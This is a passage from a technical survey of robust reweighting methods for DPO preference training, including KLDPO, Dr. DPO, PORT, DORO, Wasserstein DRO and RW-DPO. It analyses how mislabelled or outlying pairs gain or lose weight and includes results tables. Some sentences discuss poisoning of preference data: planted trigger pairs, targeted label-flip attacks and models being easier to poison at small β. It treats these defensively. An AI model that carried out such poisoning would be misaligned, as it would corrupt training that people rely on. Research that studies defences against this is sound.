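The bias always has this direction because the logarithm is concave, which means the average of the batch logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the overall mean. For Dr. DPO the sign is reversed, so small batches raise the objective, but this also moves it towards the plain average. In large batches of B pairs, the size of the bias is approximately τ/(2B) times (1/f − 1), where f is the effective sample size as a share of the dataset. With B = 128, this is below 0.01τ at f = 37% and about 0.2τ at f = 1.8%, so the bias only matters where the weights are already concentrated.

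Normalising the weights within each batch also caps the influence of any single pair. In one pass over n pairs with batch size B, each pair appears in one of n/B batches. Even if it takes all the weight in that batch, its share of the total is only B/n, the same cap as in CVaR with α = 1/B. For 10,000 pairs and batches of 128, the cap is 1.3%. But it offers little protection against outliers that make up a fixed share of the data. If 1% of pairs are outliers, 72% of batches contain at least one, and if 5% are, almost every batch does. Different outliers can then dominate one update after another, even though no single pair dominates the whole run.

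KLDPO lacks this cap if its code doesn't normalise the weights. In the ten-pair example, their sum would then be 1.9 times too large at τ = 1 and 14 times too large at τ = 0.5. This error wouldn't show up in the effective sample size, which doesn't depend on the weights' overall scale. Xu and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which adapts to the typical size of the gradients. It would cancel a constant factor, but not a sudden jump in a batch with one extreme loss. In the GPT-2 experiment they also limited the length of each gradient, which shortens the whole update without changing the pairs' relative weights.

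The loss in the code released for *Dr. DPO* produces normalised weights and has no clipping. The example command uses a batch of 64 on four processors, with each batch split into two successive steps. If each processor computes the loss on its own share, as is common, the weights are normalised over only eight pairs. Such small groups hardly affect best-case weights when outliers are rare. In the ten-pair example at β′ = 1, the flipped pair's average weight is 1.2% in batches of two, against 0.7% with all ten together. But with a flip rate of 40%, flipped pairs outnumber the others in 17% of groups of eight, and each of those groups still receives the same total weight as a clean one.

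### Products over hundreds of tokens

Some methods reweight pairs to account for the origin of the responses. A preference dataset usually contains text from an older or different model, and the current policy might rarely write anything like it. An importance weight corrects for this by dividing the response's probability under the policy π by its probability under the model μ that generated it:

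w(y) = π(y|x)/μ(y|x) = Π_t [π(y_t|x, y_<t)/μ(y_t|x, y_<t)].

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. Averages over responses from μ, weighted by w, equal averages over responses from π if μ gives nonzero probability to every response π can produce.

The weights can concentrate on a few pairs because each weight is a product of per-token probability ratios. If the policy makes every token of a 200-token response 2% more likely than μ did, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If it makes every token of another 200-token response 2% less likely, the weight is 0.018. The first response then counts about 3,000 times as much as the second, even though the policy and μ differ by only 2% on each token.

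Small deviations that don't all point the same way are less harmful, but their effect still grows with response length. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with standard deviation s, and responses are T tokens long, the effective sample size in a large dataset is the number of pairs multiplied by exp(−Ts²). With s = 0.1, this is 14% of the pairs at 200 tokens and 0.03% at 800.

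Importance weights respond to different pairs than worst-case weights do. Multiplying the weights of the two responses gives a pair the same weight whichever response the label favours, so flipping the label changes nothing. A mislabelled pair does extra damage only if the policy happens to find its responses unusually likely. Still, the two kinds of weight are closer than their purposes suggest. At β = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, the approximate KLDPO weight from above becomes exp(−h), which is

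[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] / [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)].

This is a quotient of two whole-response ratios, with the reference policy in place of μ. KLDPO at this temperature therefore has the same problem with length as uncorrected importance sampling. Because h can vary more when responses are long, the pairs with the largest weights may often be those with long responses.

The usual remedy for length is to average the log-ratios over tokens, which replaces the product of the ratios with their geometric mean. This reduces the weight from 52 to 1.02. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), proposed in 2024, applies such length-normalised weights to DPO and favours pairs whose responses the current policy is likely to produce. These weights introduce some bias because they no longer correct exactly for the difference between π and μ, but they keep the weight spread over a usable number of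 pairs.

Clipping limits the weights directly. In the ten-pair example at τ = 1, capping each weight at twice the average reduces the flipped pair's share from 63% to 20% and raises the effective sample size from 2.4 to 9.0. The cap then matters as much as the temperature, because most of the reweighting happens at the cap.

Reinforcement learning with language models uses both remedies together. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, includes settings for Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which computes importance weights for whole responses instead of single tokens. The recommended clipping limits are 0.0003 below one and 0.0004 above. These limits apply to a geometric mean over tokens, so for a response of 200 tokens they allow the full product to range from 0.94 to 1.08. GSPO doesn't train on a fixed set of preference pairs, so the same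 limits might not suit DPO, where the policy may have to move much further from the model that wrote the responses.

### Weights for single tokens

Another way to avoid extreme products is to give each token its own weight. A flipped label doesn't make every word of a response wrong, and a good answer may contain one false step. *PORT* applies this idea to noisy labels, using only the probabilities that the policy already computes. According to the paper, an earlier method, TIS-DPO, uses importance sampling for tokens but relies on external reward models.

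In each batch, PORT

1. collects the policy's log-probabilities for all tokens, from chosen and rejected responses alike,
2. converts each one to a percentile rank F between 0 and 1, and
3. compares the chosen and the rejected response position by position and gives position t the weight 1.5 · exp(−0.3 · (F_rejected − F_chosen)).

The margin then becomes a weighted sum of the differences between token log-ratios. A position loses weight when the policy finds the rejected token likelier than the chosen one, so the direction is that of best-case weighting. PORT treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. (The caption of its overview figure prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would favour suspicious tokens and contradicts the rest of the paper.)

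PORT derives its ideal token weight by minimising an upper bound on the gradient bias caused by flips. This weight falls exponentially with the flip probability times the length of the token's gradient. Both are hard to obtain in training, so PORT uses the difference in ranks instead. Across 8,752 tokens, this difference had a correlation of 0.45 with the ideal quantity, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Comparing tokens by position is also crude, because the fortieth token of one response does not correspond to the fortieth token of the other unless the two responses are nearly parallel.

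PORT also gives a sufficient condition for slight reweighting to reduce the gradient bias. For random flips, the condition is that the flip rate exceeds the average of σ(−m) over correctly labelled pairs. This can't hold at the start of training, when σ(−m) is 0.5 and down-weighting a pair removes more signal than noise. With a flip rate of 30% and equal margins on all the clean pairs, the condition requires margins above 0.85. PORT could still help before the condition is met, but the condition suggests introducing the weights gradually, for the same reason as with a fixed radius.

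Because ranks lie between 0 and 1, PORT's weights can't concentrate. They range from 1.11 to 2.02, and the effective sample size is never below 91% of the token positions. But every token also counts for more than it does in DPO, so PORT can't suppress a token in the ordinary sense. The theory requires an average weight of one, but PORT omits the normalisation by design, and its average weight is near 1.5. This multiplies the margin, so it works like making β about 1.5 times as large.

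The measured effects are still substantial. SamS is a method that selects which pairs to train on. The results below are averages over three runs on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for learning from feedback, with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, reward score | Llama 2 7B, win rate | Qwen 3 4B, reward score | Qwen 3 4B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.66 | 56.8 | 2.18 | 46.3 |
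| Dr. DPO | 3.39 | 61.6 | 2.69 | 52.5 |
| SamS | 3.68 | 64.8 | 2.84 | 53.8 |
| PORT | 3.82 | 67.6 | 2.98 | 53.6 |

PORT clearly outperforms DPO, but its lead over SamS is less clear because the standard deviations of PORT's reward scores, 0.23 and 0.16, are larger than the gaps between the two methods. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, as the flip rate rose from 20% to 40%, the share of safe answers fell from 0.45 to 0.38 for DPO but only from 0.56 to 0.53 for PORT. When most of the flips affected pairs with similar rewards, PORT scored 0.49, Dr. DPO 0.44 and DPO 0.38.

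The differences between token weights probably don't explain all of this. In one test, *PORT* split 128 pairs by how far the initial policy ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. Under DPO, the losses of both halves fell at about the same rate, while under PORT the loss of the well-separated half fell much faster. Yet the average rank differences were 0.37 and 0.06, which correspond to weights of about 1.67 and 1.53, less than 10% apart. The larger effective β may plausibly contribute to the overall gains, since Pathmanathan and colleagues found models with a smaller β easier to poison. Running ordinary DPO with β multiplied by 1.5 would show how much of the gains is left for the differences between token weights to explain.

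PORT's win rate depends only mildly on how many pairs are used to compute the ranks. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it was 39.1% with one pair, 42.8% with four and 44.3% with sixteen. Ranks need fewer pairs than exponential weights do because one extreme token can't change them by much.

### Checks during training

The effective sample size is easy to log, since the training code already has the weights. It should be calculated over the pairs that share a normalisation, which may be the eight on one processor rather than the nominal batch of 64, and from the weights multiplied by the gradient coefficients. If the code doesn't normalise the weights, their sum should be logged too. There is no universal threshold, but a value of 3 in a batch of 128 means that the model learns from only about three pairs. The simplest response is to raise τ until the value recovers, which also shows whether the benchmark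 results depended on the concentration.

Measuring the share of weight held by the top 1% of pairs requires one pass over the whole dataset, with the policy fixed and no gradients, because 1% of a batch of 128 is only one pair. If all pairs have equal weight, the share is 1%. A share near 40% suggests that the temperature is about half the standard deviation of the losses. Repeating the pass with the model in 32-bit precision shows whether rounding affected which pairs are at the top.

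The next step is to read the fifty or so heaviest pairs, preferably at two points in training. Some labelling errors, such as a preference for an answer that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, are easy to recognise. Pairs that drop off the list between the two readings were probably hard but learnable. It also helps to compare the lengths of these responses with the average. If the heaviest pairs are mostly long and otherwise ordinary, the weights reflect length. In that case the temperature is at fault rather than the data, so deleting those pairs would be the wrong fix.

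## What happens when worst-case training meets corrupted data?

The standard objection to DRO is that if the most heavily weighted pairs are labelling errors, it trains the policy on a distribution with more errors than the original data. This objection assumes that outliers have higher losses than other pairs, and for KL weights the condition can be stated exactly.

Let ε be the share of outliers, A the average of exp(ℓ/τ) over the outliers, and C the average over all other pairs. After reweighting, the outliers have the share

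q = εA / (εA + (1 − ε)C)

of the total weight, which exceeds ε whenever A is greater than C. Suppose 1% of the pairs are flipped pairs with m = −3 and the rest have m = 1. At τ = 1, A is 21.1 and C is 1.37, so the flipped pairs' share of the weight rises to 13%. Their share of the summed gradient coefficients rises from 3.5% under plain DPO to 36%.

Other kinds of outlier gain less weight. If the 1% are coin-toss pairs with a margin of zero, their share rises only to 1.5%. Planted pairs lose weight once the policy has learned their trigger, because their losses are then low. The objection therefore mainly concerns wrong labels that still conflict with the model's preferences.

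### How fast a corrupted share grows

For a fixed radius ρ, the ambiguity set limits how large the corrupted share can become. Under total variation, the adversary can move a weight of ρ from clean pairs to outliers, so the limit is ε + ρ. Under KL, it is the larger solution q of

q log(q/ε) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − ε)] = ρ,

and under chi-squared it is ε + √(2ρε(1 − ε)). The adversary reaches these limits if all the outliers have the same loss and all the other pairs share a lower one. The table starts from a corrupted share of 1%.

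| Ambiguity set | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 2% | 11% | 51% |
| KL | 2.7% | 8% | 22% |
| Chi-squared | 2.4% | 5.4% | 11% |

Under KL, a radius of only 0.1 can multiply the share of rare outliers by eight. The share of more common outliers grows by a smaller factor. At the same radius, a corrupted share of 10% can rise to 20% under total variation, 26% under KL and 23% under chi-squared. CVaR has no radius in this sense, but its cap on the weights limits the corrupted share to ε/α, which is 2% for ε = 1% and α = 0.5.

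The same growth is desirable if the 1% are minority pairs, but an adversary that sees only losses can't tell them from wrong labels.

The total-variation limits apply to the method of Mandal and colleagues, where a radius of 0.4 could raise the corrupted share from 1% to 41%. Their reward model's accuracy fell sharply at that radius. This fits the objection, but concentrating on so few pairs per batch could cause the same fall even with clean labels.

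### The link to AdaBoost

KL weighting at τ = 1 has a close relative in the exponential loss of AdaBoost. With the temperature fixed, the worst-case objective is τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)], apart from a constant. Since exp(ℓ) = 1 + exp(−m), it becomes

log E[1 + exp(−m)] = log(1 + E[exp(−m)]).

The logarithm is increasing, so the policy that minimises this expression also minimises E[exp(−m)], the average exponential loss. At other temperatures, the quantity inside the logarithm grows like exp(−m/τ) for very negative margins, so a lower temperature makes the penalty for contradicting a label steeper.

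A model with one parameter θ shows how much a single pair can matter. Suppose 99 correct pairs each have a margin of θ, and one flipped pair, whose responses differ ten times as much, has a margin of −10θ. Plain DPO settles at θ = 2.19 and gives each correct label a probability of 90%, while the exponential loss settles at θ = 0.21 and gives only 55%. Neither loss reverses the preference here, because at θ = 0 all the pairs have equal weight and the 99 correct ones outweigh the flipped one.

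Researchers have known since around 2000 that AdaBoost, which does very well on clean data, can do worse than simpler ways of combining classifiers when many labels are wrong. A common explanation is its exponential loss, which leads AdaBoost to keep raising the weight of examples it can't fit. Switching to the logistic loss doesn't entirely solve the problem, because Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that randomly flipped labels can defeat a broad class of boosting methods with convex losses, including this one, on specially constructed data.

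### The diagnosis in DORO

*DORO*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, provides evidence that outliers cause problems for DRO in practice. It studies how to train a classifier that does well on every group, such as men and women, without using group labels in training. CVaR and chi-squared DRO seem suited to this because, with a suitable radius, their worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on the worst-off group.

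The diagnostic experiment used COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting whether somebody will reoffend within two years. It had 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. The researchers trained a small neural network in three separate ways, using ordinary training, CVaR DRO and chi-squared DRO. Both DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated between passes over the data. However, their training and test losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was unlikely to be the cause.

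The researchers then trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 examples with the highest loss. They did this five times, with a fresh model each time, which left 4,049 examples. Zhai (2025), who revisits the experiment in the thesis *Contextures*, reports that both DRO methods became stable on the reduced data and did better than ordinary training. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training did only slightly worse, while both DRO methods did much worse and became unstable again.

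The removal step is weak evidence about outliers. Ordinary training was about 69% accurate on COMPAS, so many correctly recorded outcomes must contradict the model's predictions. Removing a fifth of the examples for their high loss probably removed many of these cases along with any recording errors. The flipping step is stronger evidence because the experimenters knew they had introduced wrong labels. Together, the steps show that DRO is sensitive to high-loss examples in general and to wrong labels in particular.

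### Discarding the worst losses first

The proposed remedy, also called DORO, leaves out a share ε of the training distribution as likely outliers and looks for the lowest worst-case loss that remains:

min over P′ of max over Q in U(ρ, P′) of E_Q[ℓ], where P_train = (1 − ε)P′ + εP̃.

Here U(ρ, P′) is the ambiguity set around the remaining distribution P′, and P̃ is the discarded part. The training algorithm

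1. computes and sorts the losses in a batch,
2. sets aside the share ε with the highest losses, and
3. takes a step to reduce the CVaR or chi-squared worst-case loss of the rest.

No example is permanently removed from the dataset, so one can return if its loss falls relative to the others. But a tiny change in loss can move an example from the highest weight in the batch to zero. In *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) propose a similar remedy, refining a Bayesian version of DRO by filtering out poorly fitted observations during training.

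The main experiments added two larger datasets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, used for recognising blond hair. CivilComments-Wilds has 269,038 online comments, used for detecting toxic ones. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, out of four groups for COMPAS and sixteen for each of the others, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments-Wilds |
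|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

DORO has the higher worst-group accuracy in every comparison, but some of the gains are within the uncertainty. The paper also claims a consistent gain in average accuracy, although on CelebA, adding DORO to chi-squared DRO lowered average accuracy from 83.9 to 82.2. Outliers don't always make DRO worse than ordinary training, since plain CVaR beat ordinary training by more than 12 points on the worst CelebA group.

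DORO did make accuracy more stable during training on CelebA. It reduced the standard deviation of average accuracy from 11.5 points under CVaR to 4.0, and that of worst-group accuracy from 21.5 to 16.8. With swings this large, it matters when training stops, and the researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose the best model. None of the selection rules they tried without group labels was satisfactory. A DPO dataset that doesn't record who gave each label would have the same problem.

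DORO is also sensitive to the choice of ε. With α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was highest at ε = 0.005, and larger values eventually reduced both average and worst-group accuracy. Several of the other CelebA experiments used ε = 0.01, which is more than the smallest group's share of the data (about 0.8%), so DORO could discard that entire group if it had the highest losses.

### What DORO guarantees

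*DORO* bounds the gap between the worst-case loss on clean data of the model that minimises the DORO loss and the best achievable worst-case loss on that data. The bound assumes that high losses are rare enough on clean data for the average of ℓ^(2k) to be finite. The gap is then at most of order ε^(1 − 1/(2k)) for CVaR and, if k is greater than 1, ε^(1/2 − 1/(2k)) for chi-squared DRO. With k = 2 and ε = 1%, these factors are 0.03 and 0.32, before constants that depend on the size of the losses and of the ambiguity set. No method can improve on these rates under the same assumptions.

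A second result covers the worst group directly. If σ² bounds the average squared loss on clean data for every possible model, the worst group's loss is at most the larger of

3 × (DORO loss) and (3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where α is the share of the smallest group. For α = 10%, σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the second term is 3.0. DPO's loss is already 0.69 before training, so this bound tells us little about a preference model. The second term falls below 0.69 only when fewer than about 0.05% of the pairs are outliers.

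Both results concern the exact minimiser of the DORO loss. The algorithm may not find it, because a neural network's training problem has many local optima and the set of discarded examples changes with the model. Li and colleagues criticise the method for having no bound on the algorithm's error or on the computation it needs.

### Excluding implausible distributions

DORO discards high losses, but a more general approach restricts the adversary to distributions that could plausibly describe clean data. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) show in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* that without any restriction, a total-variation adversary typically makes outlying points more extreme, which magnifies their influence.

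The restriction uses a property called resilience. A distribution has a resilient mean if deleting any share ε of it changes the mean only slightly. For example, nine values of 0 and one of 1,000 have a mean of 100, but deleting the 1,000 reduces the mean to 0. This distribution isn't resilient at ε = 10%, so the adversary isn't allowed to use it, even if it matches the observed data exactly.

For a general loss, Zhu and colleagues replace the condition on the mean with two conditions:

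1. The best parameters for the full distribution also do well after the deletion of any share ε.
2. Any parameters that do well after such a deletion also do well on the full distribution.

These conditions are useful because two distributions within total-variation distance ε of each other have a common part, which we can get from either one by deleting at most a fraction ε of its mass. The best parameters for the first distribution do well on the common part by condition 1, and therefore on the second distribution by condition 2. So a learner who finds any resilient distribution close enough to the corrupted data can safely use that distribution's best parameters.

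Zhu and colleagues use the same idea to fix DRO. They restrict the ambiguity set to resilient distributions and make its radius large enough to cover the corruption and the sampling error. If the true distribution is resilient, it lies in the restricted set, so the loss under it can't exceed the worst-case loss over that set. With unlimited data, this version of DRO gives the best possible guarantee in their framework. With limited data, they replace total variation with a weaker distance, because even a clean sample never gets close to a continuous distribution in total variation.

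Preference data can violate the second condition. In the earlier example of the misread guidelines, a policy can do well on the 95% of pairs that aren't about medicine and badly on the medical questions. KLDPO doesn't restrict its adversary to resilient distributions, so it lacks this protection even where the condition holds.

### Theories of corruption and shift together

Later work gives guarantees for specific versions of this restricted problem. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) starts from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. A few distant outliers can make this distance very large. For example, moving 1% of the data by 1,000 units adds as much to the distance as moving all the data by 10.

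They therefore ignore the share ε that would be most expensive to move and measure the distance for the rest. The adversary may use any distribution within distance ρ in this sense, provided it also satisfies a condition on clean data, such as a variance of at most 1 in every direction. With ε below one half, the learned model's expected loss on the true distribution exceeds the best possible one by at most a constant times

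L · (ρ + √(dε)),

where d is the number of dimensions and L measures how quickly the optimal model's loss changes as a data point moves. Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, apart from constants. By contrast, outliers can make the excess loss of ordinary Wasserstein DRO infinite even in simple regression problems.

The dependence on d matters for language models, whose internal features often have thousands of dimensions. If the loss depends on the data only through k linear combinations of features, k replaces d. For DPO with log-linear policies that share the reference policy's features, the margin is one such combination, so k = 1 and the corruption term is only √ε. Sampling error remains a problem because the general bound on it shrinks like n^(−1/d). With 100 dimensions, halving that factor takes 2^100 times as much data. A smaller radius is enough for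 well-behaved data, but the conditions for this may be hard to check.

Li and colleagues object that this approach doesn't really treat the outliers as errors in the training data. They prove that as the shift ρ goes to zero, the problem becomes a variant of CVaR. In CVaR, the adversary keeps the fraction 1 − ε of examples with the highest losses and drops the easiest ones, which is the opposite of what DORO does. The variance condition still limits how extreme the adversary's distribution can be, so the bound of Nietert and colleagues still holds. But flipping a preference pair reverses the sign of its feature difference without changing its length, so an ordinary flipped pair wouldn't count as an outlier under a limit on variance.

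Li and colleagues propose an alternative for linear models with a convex loss whose slope is at most ζ. A share ε of the training data is corrupt under the strong contamination model, and after training the features may shift by a Wasserstein distance of up to ρ while the labels stay the same. The worst-case loss then equals the average loss on clean data plus ρζ times a norm of the model's weights. Preparing for the shift therefore adds a fixed penalty on large weights, and a high loss does not give an example more influence.

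The remaining task is to minimise the clean average with corrupted data. Their algorithm repeatedly needs a weighted average of the feature vectors, which outliers could distort, so it computes this average with a robust estimator. If the features have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the final worst-case loss is within a constant times

σζ√ε · ‖w*‖

of the optimum when training starts from zero, where w* is the best weight vector. The bound doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, and the algorithm runs efficiently.

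Logistic regression is one of their examples, and DPO with the log-linear policies above is logistic regression on feature differences, with ζ = 1, so the guarantee applies to this simplified form of DPO if its features satisfy the assumptions. But it needs about d log d/ε examples, ignoring constants, which is more than three million for 4,096 features and ε = 1%. It also excludes changes in the labels, so it covers new prompts and responses but not users with different preferences. The theory does not cover fine-tuning a whole language model, which changes the features themselves.

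### Flipped labels in preference training

Random label flips are the simplest kind of corruption, and we can calculate their combined effect with worst-case weighting on preference training. Suppose annotators favour response A 95% of the time and the labels are then flipped at random. With unlimited data for this comparison, KLDPO's best margin is τ/(1 + τ) times plain DPO's, which is half as large at τ = 1.

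| Flip rate | Probability of preferring A, plain DPO | Probability of preferring A, KLDPO at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 81% |
| 20% | 77% | 65% |
| 40% | 59% | 55% |

Random flips already push the policy towards indifference, and worst-case weighting pushes it further. The policy still prefers response A in every row, so a measure that only checks which response it prefers would show no damage. With limited data, the smaller margins make it easier for chance or a few influential pairs to reverse that preference.

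The KLDPO and total-variation experiments described earlier didn't vary the flip rate, so they can't show how large this effect is in a language model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* addresses the question more directly by comparing its own defences with KLDPO, Wasserstein DPO, Dr. DPO and a noise-corrected DPO loss, both without an attack and with targeted attacks on 30% of the labels. In the attack scenarios, the noise-corrected loss is given the true flip rate, which wouldn't be known in practice. But its correction is exact only for random flips, so a targeted attack still violates its assumptions.

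Targeted flips can also reverse the usual objection to worst-case weighting. According to the same paper, once a policy fits the attacked labels, the opposing clean pairs may be harder to fit, so Dr. DPO doesn't necessarily suppress the attack. KLDPO would raise the weight of those clean pairs and might partly correct the damage. Early in training, before the policy has learned the wrong preference, these effects would be reversed. Which method does better may therefore depend on whether the policy learns the clean or the attacked pairs first.

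The effect of the weights may also fade if training continues long enough. Zhai analyses linear classifiers that are trained with the logistic loss and can fit every training example. If the training loss goes to zero and no example's weight vanishes, any reweighting method that settles on a direction finds the same classifier as ordinary training. This classifier maximises the smallest margin in the data, so a memorised wrong label can shape it as much as a correct one. KLDPO's weights at a fixed temperature become equal again as all the losses approach zero, so none of them vanishes. Most DPO runs stop after a few passes, long before this limit, and the weights can still make a large difference.

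Some preference methods apply the worst case only to the label instead of reweighting whole pairs. Kim and colleagues do this in DPO-PRO, and *TPO* (2026) does it with a limited share of label flips. In TPO, a larger radius lowers the best margin for a pair, which protects against overconfidence in a doubtful label without letting that pair take weight from others.

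## Can training tell a mislabelled pair from a hard or minority one?

The Sydney label is wrong, the long proof is labelled correctly, and the tactful answer reflects a minority preference. If all three have the same margin, any formula that turns losses into weights will give them the same weight.

It would help to know the true margin d, the difference in reward between the two responses for annotators in general, but the model's margin is only an estimate of it. For the proof, the estimate is badly wrong, and a better model's estimate would agree with the label. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that many high-loss pairs are hard but still useful, so they limit the influence of high-loss pairs instead of discarding them. For the other two pairs, even knowing d exactly would leave some doubt.

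### The best possible detector with one label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu calculate how much doubt remains in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They assume that d is known, that each pair has one label, and that this label is equally likely to be reliable or reversed. A reliable label names the better response with probability σ(|d|), and a reversed label names it with probability σ(−|d|). The best rule is to call a label reversed whenever it names the worse response. It fails if a reliable annotator happens to pick the worse response, or if a reversal turns such a pick into a label that looks correct. Either way the probability is σ(−|d|), so the smallest possible error is

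1/(1 + exp(|d|)).

Real flip rates are presumably well below the 50% assumed here. If the flip rate is ρ, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a label naming the worse response was flipped:

ρ · exp(|d|) / (ρ · exp(|d|) + 1 − ρ).

| True margin, absolute value | Smallest error, equal odds | Probability that a label for the worse response was flipped, ρ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
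| 2 | 12% | 45% |
| 3.5 | 3% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% |

At a flip rate of 10%, a suspicious label is more likely to be wrong than right only if the margin |d| exceeds log 9, or about 2.2. Below that, accepting every label gives the fewest errors but leaves every flip undetected. Many real pairs probably have margins below 2.2. If all pairs had the same margin and none were flipped, an agreement rate of 73% between annotators would imply a margin of about 1.65.

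Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder than classifying one pair. With n pairs at the same margin, the expected number of mistakes is roughly n · exp(−|d|), which drops below one only when |d| exceeds log n. For 20,000 pairs, log n is 9.9, and at that margin a reliable annotator would choose the worse response about once in 20,000 comparisons. If every pair had |d| = 3.5, the best rule would misclassify almost 600 of them.

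Luo and colleagues prove that when margins are at least slightly above log n, the probability of recovering all the flips approaches one as the dataset grows. If a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant, that probability goes to zero. If each pair is as likely to be flipped as not, a hundred pairs at |d| = 3.5 are enough to reduce it to 5%.

Undetected label flips tend to be the less harmful ones. In the linear model that Luo and colleagues analyse, clear-cut pairs determine which response the model ranks higher, and close calls mainly determine the size of its margins. Undetected flips among close calls therefore make the model less confident than it should be, but they don't usually reverse its preferences.

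Minority pairs pose a different problem. If a group of annotators has exactly the opposite preference, with a margin of −d, their labels have the same probabilities as reversed labels from the majority. A larger |d| makes it easier to see that a label goes against the majority, but it doesn't help distinguish an error from a minority preference.

### Flag accuracy in a language-model run

In practice the policy has to estimate the true margins from the same labels it is supposed to check. Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, lowers a pair's reliability weight when the policy strongly contradicts the label. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, some with randomly flipped labels, and they knew which pairs were flipped. They count a pair as flagged if its weight is below 1. The table gives the flags used in the second of two passes over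 the data.

| Flip rate | Flipped pairs flagged | Other pairs flagged | Share of flags that are flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

RW-DPO flags a flipped pair 2.3 to 2.9 times as often as an unflipped pair. A flag is therefore about as informative as a contradicting label would be if the true margin were known to be 1. At a flip rate of 10%, deleting the flagged pairs would remove three unflipped pairs for every flipped one and leave 69% of the flips in the data. This is a good reason to reduce the weights of flagged pairs, as RW-DPO does here, rather than delete the pairs or reverse their labels.

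The flags may be somewhat more accurate than these numbers show, because UltraFeedback already contained wrong labels before any were flipped, and each of those that RW-DPO flags counts as a false alarm. Luo and colleagues also report that the share of correct flags rose from 17–42% after one pass to 24–50% after two. They attribute this to clearer margins in a better-trained policy, but the longer runs also used a stricter threshold for flagging, which could explain part of the improvement.

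Detection was far better in simulations with a linear model and flips restricted to clear-cut pairs. With flips only at |d| ≥ 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped pairs and 0.8% of the others. With flips at |d| ≥ 1.5, it flagged 70% and 1.2%. We would expect weaker detection in the language-model runs, based on both the theory and the simulations, because the flips were random, with many presumably on close pairs, and the policy's margins were less accurate.

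A good final model doesn't prove that a method identified the flipped pairs. PLC-DPO, which mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, achieved almost the same average win rate as RW-DPO in these runs. But the share of its correction that fell on flipped pairs equalled the flip rate, which is what choosing pairs at random would give. Luo and colleagues computed this share from the final model, which may have memorised some flips, so PLC-DPO's targeting could have been better earlier in training. Even so, a method can apparently improve the answers by weakening many labels slightly, without identifying which ones are wrong.

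All such methods also need most labels to be right where it matters. The likelihood in RW-DPO stays the same if we reverse every label and swap "reliable" with "reversed" for every pair. The method resolves this ambiguity by starting from an ordinary DPO fit and adding a penalty for each label it treats as reversed. If flips share a feature, as with the misread medical guidelines, the ordinary fit may already have learned the wrong rule. Luo and colleagues describe a similar case in which RW-DPO stays near the wrong solution even though only a minority of labels are flipped.

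### Sources of outside information

The most direct remedy is to collect more labels for the same pair. At a true margin of 1, a single independent label favours the worse response 27% of the time, the majority of five labels 12%, and the majority of nine 7%. This identifies labels that depart from the usual choice, but a four-to-one split could reflect either a careless click or a real difference in taste. Asking the same person again is a better way to tell these apart, because a slip is unlikely to happen twice, whereas a real preference should persist. A misreading of the guidelines would also persist, so a repeated answer may still be invalid.

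Annotator identities let us combine evidence across pairs. If two groups have opposite preferences, with a margin of 1 on every pair, we would assign a person to the wrong group 27% of the time from one label, but only about 1% of the time from 21 labels. We could also fit a model to some of a person's choices and test it on the rest. The model should predict those choices better than chance if the person has a minority preference, but not if they were randomly careless.

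The responses themselves may show where mistakes are likely. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability ε for each pair with logistic regression. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the responses' lengths, their log-probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. It takes the average and the absolute difference of each quantity over the two responses, so swapping the label changes nothing. If p is the policy's probability for the recorded label before any flip, FA-DPO models the probability of observing that label as

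(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Suppose p is 5%. If the features imply ε = 2%, the chance that this label was flipped is 28%. If they imply ε = 20%, the chance is 83%. Two pairs with the same loss can therefore have very different chances of being mislabelled, depending on their features.

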